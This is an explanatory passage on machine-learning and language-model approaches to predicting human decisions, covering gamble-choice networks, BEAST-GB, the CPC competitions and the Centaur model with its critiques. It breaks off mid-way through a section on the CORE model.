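A neural network for two options takes a list of numbers describing them and returns one number between 0 and 1, the predicted share of people who will choose the first. The networks in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) took 12 numbers describing a pair of gambles, such as the prizes and their probabilities, and a number showing how many rounds people had already played.

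A logit is the smallest network of this kind. A larger one puts layers of units between the features and the predicted share. Each unit computes its own weighted sum and bends the result, for example by replacing negative values with zero. With one such layer, the predicted share $q$ is

$$h = s(Wx + b), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c \cdot h + d)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $s$ is the bending function, $h$ holds the units' outputs, and $W$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are numbers to fit. Bending lets a unit respond to combinations of features, such as a possible loss in one gamble when the other is safe, without an analyst having to specify them.

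Fitting the network starts with random weights. The computer compares the predicted shares with the observed ones, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the squared error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many times.

Bourgin and colleagues' preferred network had three layers, with 200, 275 and 100 units. If fully connected, it would have about 85,000 weights. A 2015 prediction competition, CPC15, had supplied only 90 pairs of gambles for fitting, so a network that large could memorise them. Standard machine learning methods given only the description of the gambles predicted the competition's test data badly.

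Bourgin and colleagues therefore collected choices13k, a dataset of more than 240,000 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles. Each online worker saw 20 pairs and chose between the gambles in each pair five times. Workers received \$0.75 plus a tenth of their winnings from one randomly selected pair.

On average, only 16 people judged each pair, so the observed shares are noisy. If individual choice rates for a pair have a variance of 0.12, the expected squared error of a 16-person average as an estimate of the population share is 0.12/16, or 0.0075. Even a perfect model would have a squared error of about that size.

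### Learning the utility function, and then more

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 of these pairs to find out which assumptions reduce accuracy. They fitted a series of networks, each less constrained than the last. In the table, $x$ stands for a gamble's payoffs and $p$ for their probabilities. The last column gives the share of pairs for which the network and most participants favoured the same gamble.

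| Network | What it learns | Majority predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | $u$ in $V(A) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$ | 81.4% |
| Neural prospect theory | $u$ and $\pi$ in $V(A) = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\, u(x_i)$ | 82.3% |
| Value-based | Any value $V(A) = f(x_A, p_A)$ | |
| Context-dependent | Any share $P(A) = g(x_A, p_A, x_B, p_B)$ | 84.8% |

The first network learns only a curve that turns payoffs into utilities. The rest of the model is the usual formula, with a logit at the end. The learned curve resembled the ones economists had designed by hand, flattening for large payoffs and treating gains and losses differently. After training on a quarter of the data, it predicted choices better than any of those curves.

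The second network also learns how much weight to give each probability. It overweighted low and medium probabilities, but much less than the usual estimates for prospect theory imply. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to the wider range of gambles they used. The 1992 version of prospect theory, which weights cumulative probabilities, did better than the original on small amounts of data but slightly worse on the full dataset. Its popularity may therefore be partly due to the small size of earlier experiments.

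A value-based network can combine payoffs and probabilities in any way, as long as it computes each gamble's value separately. Moving to this network reduced squared error more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory did. Letting the network use information about both gambles together produced the largest reduction.

That last gain suggests that people value a gamble differently depending on which gamble it is paired with. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the networks predict choice shares pooled across people, and these can be inconsistent with a single utility scale even if each person values every option independently. But Peterson and colleagues found similar results for individual participants in a second dataset of 1,000 pairs, so pooling probably isn't the whole explanation.

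They tested which part of the context mattered by letting a gamble's utilities depend on selected information. Including the other payoffs within the same gamble helped only marginally. Adding the other gamble's payoffs helped a great deal, and adding the probabilities helped little more. Prospect theory did particularly badly when one gamble was better in every respect, and when the choice was between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble. Shubatt and Yang's model would predict the first of these failures, since a choice without tradeoffs is easy and should be less noisy.

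Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model, the mixture of theories. It has two utility functions and two probability weighting functions, and small networks look at both gambles to decide how to blend them:

$$V(A) = \sum_i \left[m\,u_1(x_i) + (1-m)\,u_2(x_i)\right]\left[k\,\pi_1(p_i) + (1-k)\,\pi_2(p_i)\right]$$

The blending weights $m$ and $k$ lie between 0 and 1 and can differ from pair to pair. After training, $u_1$ weighted gains and losses equally, while $u_2$ gave losses more weight. $\pi_1$ left probabilities unchanged, while $\pi_2$ overweighted small ones. If $u_2$ gave losses twice the weight of gains, the blend at $m = 0.5$ would give them one and a half times the weight. For pairs in which one gamble is better in every respect, the model does not use this formula and always predicts the same choice share.

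The mixture predicted the majority choice for 84.2% of pairs, almost matching the unrestricted network, and needed less data. When the researchers adjusted it to individual participants, its squared error on new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. Its advantage over prospect theory is therefore much smaller for one person's choices than for choice shares pooled across people.

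The same approach works for games where a player's payoff depends on what another player does. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) analysed over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 such games and found that a neural network predicted them better than the leading theories.

### A network that obeys random utility theory

A context-dependent network can represent any pattern of choices, including ones that no population of consistent people could produce. *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* (Aouad and Désir, 2022) introduces RUMnet, a network that can learn complicated utilities but whose predictions always match those of a population in which each person picks the option with the highest utility for them.

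The model assumes that choices depend on some things nobody recorded, such as how far a bus stop is from someone's home. One set of small networks takes an option's features $x$ and produces $K$ versions of its unrecorded qualities, $\varepsilon_1(x), \dots, \varepsilon_K(x)$. Another set does the same for a person with traits $z$, producing $\nu_1(z), \dots, \nu_K(z)$. A further network, $N$, turns all of this into a utility. RUMnet applies the logit formula to every combination and averages the results:

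$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{a=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K} \frac{e^{N(x_i,\, \varepsilon_a(x_i),\, z,\, \nu_b(z))}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{N(x_j,\, \varepsilon_a(x_j),\, z,\, \nu_b(z))}}$$

With $K = 2$ there are four combinations. If A's utility exceeds B's by 2, 2, 1 and −1 across these combinations, the logit probabilities are 0.88, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.27, and the predicted share for A is their average, 0.69.

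RUMnet is a latent class logit whose utilities are flexible functions of the features. It handles the red bus problem because two buses with the same recorded features also get the same unrecorded qualities, so their utilities rise and fall together. Unlike a mixture of rankings over named products, it can also score a new product.

Aouad and Désir proved that a RUMnet can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, under conditions like those of McFadden and Train. Every RUMnet is also a random utility model, so it satisfies regularity and can't reproduce an increase in the target's share when a decoy is added. A RUMnet could fit the snack data that Si reanalysed, but not Si's hypothetical shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6.

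This restriction may help when data are limited. On two real datasets, RUMnets predicted about as well as other leading methods, while random forests, which don't model utility, became less accurate in some settings. Aouad and Désir suspect that the forests lost accuracy because their input grows with the number of products and features. They also derived an upper limit on how much worse a RUMnet can predict new choices than the choices it was fitted to, which doesn't grow with $K$.

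### How BEAST imagines outcomes

Another way to restrict a learned model is to start from a specific psychological theory. For gambles, the most successful choice has been BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. Ido Erev and colleagues developed it around the 2015 competition, and it uses neither a curved utility function nor probability weights. A simulated person makes a choice as follows:

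1. They estimate the average payout of each gamble. If the probabilities are known, this estimate is correct.
2. They imagine a few outcomes of each gamble and average them.
3. They add the two numbers for each gamble, plus some random error. The error is smaller if one gamble is clearly better.
4. They choose the gamble with the higher total.

*How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the published settings, in which each simulated person imagines one to three outcomes and has an error scale between 0 and 7. The simulated people therefore differ, and the predicted share comes from simulating many of them. *How Many Mechanisms?* used 1,500 for each pair.

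Suppose the choice is between \$3 for sure and a 10% chance of \$40. People can imagine outcomes in four ways:

| Sampling tool | What the person imagines | What it tends to favour here |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Outcomes as likely as stated | The sure \$3 |
| Equal weighting | Winning and losing equally likely | The gamble, if they imagine more than one outcome |
| Sign | All gains equally good, all losses equally bad | The sure \$3 |
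| Pessimism | The worst outcome | The sure \$3 |

The gamble's average payout is \$4, so it starts \$1 ahead of the sure \$3. Someone who uses the unbiased tool and imagines three outcomes sees no win 73% of the time, because $0.9^3 = 0.73$. The imagined average then favours the sure money by \$3, which puts the gamble \$2 behind. Without random error, this person takes the sure money. A person who imagines only one outcome takes it 90% of the time. If random error has a standard deviation of 3.5, a deficit of \$2 leads to the sure \$3 only 72% of the time.

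Prospect theory with its 1992 parameter estimates predicts the opposite choice. It overweights the 10% chance, so it values the gamble at 4.8 and the sure \$3 at 2.6. In BEAST, small unbiased samples usually leave out rare events.

*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) attributes the difference to what the theories assume about how people use descriptions. Prospect theory assumes that people believe the stated probabilities and value each gamble in isolation. BEAST assumes that people behave as if they doubt the description and use it to recall what worked in similar situations.

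The top 13 of the 25 entries in the 2015 competition were all variants of BEAST. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) reports that its entry, an early hybrid of psychology and machine learning, came fourteenth.

### Two ways to combine BEAST with machine learning

Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to produce training data, which requires no participants. They generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles like those in the 2015 competition and had BEAST predict the choice share for each pair. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions, then continued training it on real choices, changing the weights only slightly at each step. Because the network is already close to BEAST before it trains on real choices, it only has to learn corrections and can make use of even a small dataset.

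BEAST-GB, by contrast, uses BEAST's prediction as a feature. The GB stands for gradient boosting, the method that produces boosted trees like those Salvadé and Hillel used for travel choices. The model has four kinds of input:

- the description of the two gambles
- simple comparisons, such as the difference between their average payouts
- comparisons based on the ideas behind BEAST, such as how often one gamble would pay more than the other
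- BEAST's own prediction of the share

If BEAST tends to underestimate how often people choose gambles that usually pay more, a tree can split on that feature and raise the prediction. This leaves BEAST unchanged, avoiding the long simulations needed to refit it.

### The 2018 competition

BEAST-GB won a second competition, CPC18, described in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019). Entrants received data on 210 pairs of gambles. People had chosen between the two gambles in each pair 25 times, and from the sixth round they saw what both would have paid. Entrants had to predict how the average choice rate would change over the 25 rounds for 60 new pairs. They submitted their code before the organisers revealed those pairs, so nobody could tune a model to them.

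Forty-six teams registered, but only some finished. They made 20 submissions, all but one of which used some behavioural theory. Plonsky and colleagues ranked the submissions by squared error. The error multiplied by 100 was 0.569 for BEAST-GB and 0.589 for the best purely behavioural model. The 12 best submissions all built on BEAST or on features derived from it.

The hybrid's lead over the best behavioural model was too small to be strong evidence that it predicts better. When the organisers drew random sets of 60 pairs from the test pairs, with repeats allowed, the behavioural model did better in 40% of the sets. The theory-free entry did significantly worse than the winner, though one entry is a poor basis for judging the theory-free approach.

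Removing inputs from BEAST-GB gives clearer evidence that the theory helped. Without BEAST's prediction, the model's completeness fell from 92.6% to 82.8%, and its squared error more than doubled. Removing the comparisons inspired by BEAST lowered completeness by less than two percentage points, and removing the simple comparisons hardly changed it.

The choice of theory also affected completeness. On choices made before any feedback and with known probabilities, a boosted model that used BEAST's prediction was 90% complete. One that used the best of the other theories tested, a version of prospect theory, was 67% complete, even though the researchers had fitted that theory to these data and had not refitted BEAST.

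A separate contest asked entrants to predict individuals' choices. The organisers picked 30 people and hid each person's choices on five pairs. Entrants could see how that person had chosen on 25 other pairs, and how at least 90 other people had chosen on the five hidden pairs. None of the 12 submissions beat the simplest forecast, which was that each person would behave like the average of the others. The winning entry was a version of the same idea.

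In the travel data, by contrast, a person's earlier trips greatly improved predictions of the next one. Travellers face similar choices every day, whereas these gamblers faced new pairs, and a person's taste for risk on one pair may be of little use in predicting their choice on the next. With only 150 combinations of person and pair, the contest could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from individual histories.

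### More choices and simpler gambles

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, report that BEAST-GB also beat neural networks and dozens of behavioural theories on two larger datasets. The April 2024 revision of their preprint gives the following completeness scores:

| Dataset | BEAST alone | BEAST-GB |
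|---|---|---|
| CPC18 | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| choices13k | 65.8% | 96.2% |
| HAB22, 15 experiments on simple gambles | 36% | 94.8% |

On choices13k, BEAST-GB had a squared error of 0.0084, compared with 0.0113 for Peterson and colleagues' context-dependent network. When trained on only 176 pairs of gambles, 2% of the training data, it still did slightly better than the network trained on all of them, which suggests that building in a theory helps when data are scarce.

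With all the data, the theory mattered less. Removing BEAST's prediction raised the error only from 0.0084 to 0.0086, which was not statistically significant. Also removing the comparisons inspired by BEAST raised it to 0.0092, still below the network's 0.0113. So about three quarters of BEAST-GB's advantage over the network remained without any of BEAST's ideas. This remaining advantage may come from the boosted trees, which often do well on tables of features, or from the way the researchers described the gambles.

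HAB22 tests what happens when the theory fails. Its gambles have at most two outcomes, and people chose without feedback. BEAST predicted these choices poorly, partly because it gives a lot of weight to average payouts, and participants in many of these experiments gave them little attention. But BEAST still ranked the pairs well. Its predicted shares had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the observed ones, so the boosted trees could keep the ranking and correct the bias.

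The best of 53 behavioural models on HAB22 was a version of prospect theory with a completeness of 93.8%, one percentage point below BEAST-GB. For simple gambles without feedback, a forecaster would lose little predictive accuracy by using prospect theory instead of BEAST-GB.

### Noise that belongs to the dataset

In all these tests, the fitting and test data came from the same source. To see how well BEAST-GB transfers, Plonsky and colleagues fitted it to 14 of the HAB22 experiments and predicted the remaining one. Its average completeness was 85.3%, about ten percentage points lower than before.

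Some pairs of gambles appeared in more than one experiment, so the choice rate in one experiment could also be used to predict the rate in another. This prediction had a squared error of about 0.0137, compared with 0.0123 for BEAST-GB. BEAST-GB was more accurate because observed rates contain sampling error and participants in different experiments behave differently. However, all but one of the 15 experiments took place in laboratories, so the test provides little evidence about predicting online choices from laboratory data.

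Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of transfer in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. They trained models on the laboratory choices from the 2015 competition or on choices13k, then tested each model on both datasets. The table shows squared error times 100 on the test data.

| Training data and model | Laboratory test | choices13k test |
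|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Laboratory, random forest with psychological features | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Laboratory, network pretrained on BEAST | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Same network with added decision noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| choices13k, network pretrained on BEAST | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| choices13k, network without pretraining | 1.94 | 1.30 |

The network trained on laboratory data had an error of 0.53 on that data, but 2.77 on the online data. Networks trained on the online data, choices13k, also did worse on the laboratory data, despite having seen far more gambles. Each network predicted new pairs of gambles from its own source well, so memorisation can't explain these results. Thomas and colleagues call the problem dataset bias, meaning that the two groups of participants behaved in systematically different ways.

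Few pairs of gambles appear in both datasets, so the researchers compared the two networks' predictions. Three features best predicted how these differed, all measuring how strongly one gamble should be expected to pay more than the other. When the laboratory network predicted that a large majority would choose the better gamble, the online network predicted a smaller majority. Even when one gamble was better in every respect, online participants' choices were closer to an even split.

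Thomas and colleagues therefore assumed that some online participants guess and that the rest choose as the laboratory network predicts, with extra noise. If $g$ is the share of guessers, $q$ the laboratory prediction and $\eta$ the noise, the online share is

$$q' = \frac{g}{2} + (1-g) \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \eta)}}$$

Suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose the better gamble, 20% of online participants guess, and the noise is equally likely to be +2 or −2. Participants who don't guess then choose the better gamble 86% of the time on average, and participants overall choose it 79% of the time.

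This correction cut the network's error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53, lower than that of any other model trained on laboratory data. It also raised the error on the laboratory data from 0.53 to 1.43, so the additional noise describes the online participants and not people in general. The correction closed only part of the gap, since the networks trained on choices13k still predicted that dataset better. It also requires estimates of how much people guess and how noisy they are, so someone predicting a new population would first need some of that population's choices.

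Guessing could also account for some of the context effects that Peterson and colleagues found. If 20% of participants guess, no gamble can get much more than 90% of the choices. Suppose 85% choose A over B and 85% choose B over C. A value-based network adds the two utility gaps and predicts 97% for A over C, which is above that limit. A context-dependent network can learn the limit, so its advantage would then partly reflect how carefully people answered. So could the fixed share that the mixture of theories predicts when one gamble is better in every respect.

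Low stakes, as well as inattention, could explain the noisier choices. The online workers received a tenth of their winnings and couldn't lose money. In the later laboratory experiments for the 2018 competition, participants received the full payoff from one choice and left with about \$11 on average. Someone with little at stake may care less which gamble they get, and as with the two doctors earlier, we can't tell indifference from erratic choice by looking at choice shares. The groups also differed in makeup, since most of the laboratory participants were students. To separate these causes, experimenters would have to give both groups the same gambles and vary the pay.

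## Language models that predict people's choices

The networks that predicted choices between gambles took a fixed list of numbers describing the gambles as input, so they can't predict a choice between two kidney patients. A language model takes text, and researchers can describe almost any choice in words, so one model can predict people's choices in gambles, slot-machine games and moral dilemmas.

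A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To get a forecast, researchers write out the question, stop where the person's answer would begin, and read off the probability of each permitted answer. If the only permitted answers are "A" and "B", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.42 and 0.18, A has 70% of their combined probability.

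### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest method is prompting, which puts information about a person into the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. The prompt can describe the person, for example by age and occupation, or list choices they have already made. Past choices can distinguish two people who share a description. Researchers often call a model given detailed information about one person that person's digital twin.

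Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on transcripts of many people's choices, so that its forecasts move closer to what people do. A fine-tuned model still takes a prompt, which can include a record of one person's choices.

A chatbot prompted to act as a study participant may predict people's choices less accurately than the base model it came from. Developers train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through further stages called post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models on a large collection of psychological experiments and found that post-training consistently made them worse at predicting people, regardless of their family, size or training objective. A likely reason is that post-training rewards good answers, while predicting people also requires anticipating their mistakes.

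### What earlier answers reveal

In the first kidney pair, 63% of answers favoured patient A, and people gave their own usual answer about 86% of the time. Suppose that 68% of people usually pick A, the rest usually pick B, and everyone is 86% consistent. The best forecast for a stranger is 63%. If we have seen that person pick A once, the forecast for the same question rises to

$$P(A \mid \text{picked A before}) = \frac{0.68 \times 0.86^2 + 0.32 \times 0.14^2}{0.63} = 0.81$$

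If they picked B, it falls to 0.33. Answers to other questions help too, though usually less. For example, someone who has favoured the patient with more dependents five times in a row probably cares about dependents.

A person's history is valid evidence of their tastes, their decision rule and how carefully they answer. People may also repeat past choices out of habit. SciTechDaily's *Psychologists find past actions influence decisions more than previously thought* describes research at Dresden University of Technology with over 700 participants. The research found that earlier actions shape current decisions more strongly than scientists had believed.

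But a model can also predict well just by repeating a person's last choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a game of 100 rounds and two slot machines. The first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after round 50. Suppose a player starts on the first machine, notices the change after a few rounds and switches once. A forecaster that always predicts the previous choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, without using any information about payouts. If this forecaster plays the game itself, it picks one machine and never switches.

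### How Centaur works

Centaur is the best-known language model fine-tuned on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They trained it on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, including gambles, slot-machine tasks, memory tests and category learning.

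The researchers manually rewrote every experiment as text. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session: the instructions, what the participant saw on each trial, how they responded and what feedback they received.

Fine-tuning all of Llama's parameters would be expensive, so the researchers kept them fixed and added small adapters. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input $X$ by a table of numbers $W$, Centaur computes

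$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

Training adjusts only $L_1$ and $L_2$, while $\alpha$ scales their effect. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers, while $L_1$ (1,000 by 8) and $L_2$ (8 by 1,000) contain 16,000 in total. Across the whole model, the adapters add about 100 million parameters, an increase of only 0.15%.

Training minimised Centaur's log loss on people's responses, but not on the wording of the instructions or feedback. Each forecast could use the instructions and everything earlier in the transcript. Training made only one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting.

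### Held-out tests

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The table shows log loss per response. The task-specific models include prospect theory for gambles and reward-learning models for slot machines.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific models |
|---|---|---|---|
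| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

In the first row, Centaur's loss corresponds to assigning a typical probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the task-specific models. Centaur predicted choices better than these models in all but one experiment.

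The new story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets. In the third test, the task-specific model used parameters from the two-machine game and did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10. Centaur also did better than Llama in six other types of experiment, including the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in one of them.

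The comparison with task-specific models was uneven because Centaur could adjust its forecasts to each new person as the transcript grew, while each task-specific model used one set of parameters for everybody. Prospect theory, for example, gave every participant the same forecast for a given pair of gambles. Namazova and colleagues point out that researchers normally fit task-specific models to each participant and test them on that person's remaining trials.

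In a further analysis, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur exceeded the estimated accuracy ceiling on choices13k, the large set of gambles from the previous section, and on choices between earlier and later payments. This was possible because the usual estimate of the ceiling leaves out patterns across one person's answers. When Centaur predicted each choice without the person's earlier answers, it only matched the task-specific models and got about halfway to the ceiling. Its lead over those models in these two experiments therefore came from the participants' earlier answers, not from a better account of how people value gambles or delays.

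Llama was given the same histories and still did worse, so fine-tuning helped. But some of that gain may come only from learning the answer format. Namazova and colleagues followed the Centaur scoring method, which uses the probability a model gives the participant's answer among all possible tokens. In the earlier example, this gives A a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.70, and a model can improve its score just by learning which answers the experiment allows.

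### Smaller models and new experiments

Oh and Gobet (2026) separated the effects of fine-tuning and model size in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They fine-tuned fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. Their main comparison used eight of these, each with at least 0.6 billion parameters.

Model size hardly mattered when predicting the choices of new people in familiar experiments. The eight models' log loss ranged from 0.509 to 0.537, and the researchers' own reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. These figures are averages over experiments, so they aren't comparable with the 0.44 above. Fine-tuning reduced the loss by 0.188 on average, about ten times the reduction from using the largest model in a family instead of the smallest.

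For 18 unfamiliar experiments, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. The best model without fine-tuning had a loss of 0.869, and only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat it. A researcher with a new kind of experiment may therefore predict choices better by prompting a large base model with people's earlier choices than by using a small model fine-tuned on other experiments.

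Extra participants in the same experiments added less and less. Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they didn't vary the range.

### Removing the task

If Centaur understands an experiment, its predictions should get worse when the description of the experiment is removed. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that it could still beat task-specific models when the prompt didn't describe the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the choice history was removed. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

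Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompt in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time a response was due.

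Centaur beat the task-specific models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the false ones. With only the choices left, it still beat them on two of the four. But it always did best with the original prompt, so it made some use of the rest of the text.

Press coverage made the result sound more dramatic. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the false instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. Liu and Ding's test measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices that people had made, not whether its answers were correct.

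The false instruction is an odd test of prediction because the participants never saw it, so a forecast of J would often have been wrong. After a few trials, the transcript also makes clear that the person isn't following the instruction. Ignoring it is then the right way to predict that person's next choice, but it is a serious fault in a simulated participant, since an experimenter may want to know how people would react to new instructions. Testing only the first choice, before the transcript contains any history, would better separate prediction from simulation.

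Live Science asked the Centaur team about this criticism but had not received a reply by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the outlet that four tasks were too few to refute the broader research programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

Oh and Gobet ran a wider test on 27 experiments, with their own fine-tuned models instead of Centaur. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change to the prompt. With $k$ possible answers, guessing has a log loss of $\ln k$, and the share that survives is

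$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss with the changed prompt}}{\ln k - \text{loss with the full prompt}}$$

The last column of the table applies their average results to a two-option experiment in which the full prompt gives a loss of 0.44.

| Prompt | $R$ | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Details of options and feedback replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 | 0.72 |
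| Choice history and a list of permitted answers | −0.26 | 0.76 |

Removing the instructions made the predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found, but hiding what participants saw and what feedback they got eliminated the models' advantage. On average, then, these models did not predict people from their past choices alone, although past choices were enough in some of the experiments that Xie and Zhu examined.

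A negative $R$ means that the models made confident mistakes, perhaps because their training didn't include prompts with the details missing. The best possible forecast from a person's history can't be worse than guessing, because a forecaster can always ignore the history and guess. The test therefore shows what these models rely on, but not how much information the history contains. To measure that, researchers would have to train a model on choice histories alone.

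Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from three unrelated objects, so the order carried no information, and shuffling barely changed the predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. This suggests that the models had learned when order matters, but there was only one experiment of each kind.

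### Simulating a population

Predicting choices one at a time is easier than simulating a person, because each new prediction starts from what the real person has just done. In a simulation, the model's own choices go into its transcript, so early errors can build up.

A simulated population also has to reproduce the spread of people's answers. If a model gives patient A in the kidney pair a probability of 63% and always reports its most likely answer, all 100 simulated participants choose A. Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities restores the split between A and B. But if each simulated person's answer is drawn twice independently, the two answers differ 47% of the time, compared with 24% for people who each choose their usual answer 86% of the time. To match both the split and the rate of contradiction, the simulation must use each person's first answer to update the forecast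 for the second, as in the earlier calculation.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way on the short and long slot-machine games described earlier. Simulated players earned an average of 54.1 points (standard deviation 2.89), close to real players' average of 52.8 (standard deviation 2.90). Part of the spread in earnings comes from random variation in the machines' payouts, so the similar spread is only weak evidence that the simulated players differ from each other as people do.

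The spaceship game gives better evidence. Some people repeat choices that led to treasure, while others work out which spaceship usually goes to which planet. Centaur's simulated players included both types, as well as players who combined the two strategies, as the human participants did.

Namazova and colleagues got less favourable results. In the game where the odds swap after round 50, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less well when it played by itself. Some simulated players never left the first machine, and others seemed to choose at random throughout, so the players varied widely but in the wrong ways. The choices to be predicted in this test came from a simple learning model, not from people, so the comparison of predictions is less informative than the failure to adapt.

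In the short and long slot-machine games, Centaur's simulated players didn't show people's typical shift from exploring to choosing the better machine. Binz and colleagues had measured total earnings and exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often players chose the better machine as the game went on. A simulation can match people on the first two measures without matching them on the third. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a task-specific model was better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation.

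### What a good forecast explains

Many critics object that Centaur contains no theory of how people think. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody had tested it severely on the effects that matter to psychological theories, and that it behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Bowers and colleagues add that even if Centaur passed such tests, successful prediction wouldn't be an explanation.

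In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur rules out too little. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember things better as time passes, but a language model could probably learn this pattern if the data contained it. This resembles the earlier objection that prospect theory fitted invented valuations fairly well. Binz and colleagues did show that Centaur, like human participants, was better at predicting the moves of humans in economic games (64% correct) than those of an artificial player (35%). But this doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection, which concerns what the model could have learned from other data.

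Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether other language models could fit people's behaviour in the spaceship game as well as Centaur does. They gave these models information about the game's structure without fine-tuning them on it. The models fitted the behaviour about as well, and in some cases the difference from Centaur wasn't statistically significant. If quite different systems predict behaviour equally well, we can't tell from their predictions which of them works as people do.

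Marcel Binz partly agreed in The New York Times (2025), saying that Centaur didn't yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box", but he hoped it could serve as a benchmark for theories.

### Using the model to find a rule

Binz and colleagues had already tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Given people's choices, the language model DeepSeek-R1 produced a rule: pick the product that more experts like, and if there is a tie, follow the most accurate expert.

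The rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In these, people had followed a better expert against the majority. So they replaced the strict rule with a blend of counting experts and trusting the best ones:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_3 + \tfrac{1}{8}x_4\right) + (1-\sigma)(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$$

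Each $x$ is 1 if that expert likes the product and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ measures how much a person favours the best experts. Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, and all but the first like product B. B scores 1 point higher on the number of experts who like it, while A scores a quarter of a point higher on the part that gives better experts more weight. Someone with $\sigma = 0.9$ therefore prefers A by 0.125 points.

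On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), the strict rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the blend 71.7. The blend, a simple formula, matched Centaur, a model with 70 billion parameters, which supports Binz's case for using Centaur as a benchmark.

Binz and colleagues' psychological conclusion, that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted features, is weaker because the blend is itself a weighted sum. With $\sigma = 0.9$, the four experts have weights of 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. The weighted sum it outperformed had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the comparison may only show that people rely more on the best expert than those fixed weights imply.

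### A much smaller model with a theory built in

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, respond more directly to the complaint about theory, with a model called CORE. It reads transcripts as Centaur does but has only 452,608 parameters and no knowledge from general text. Its parts come from established ideas about memory and learning. With a single number $h$ as the memory, the central step would be

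$$h_t = \alpha h_{t-1} + \beta\,(x_t - \alpha h_{t-1})$$

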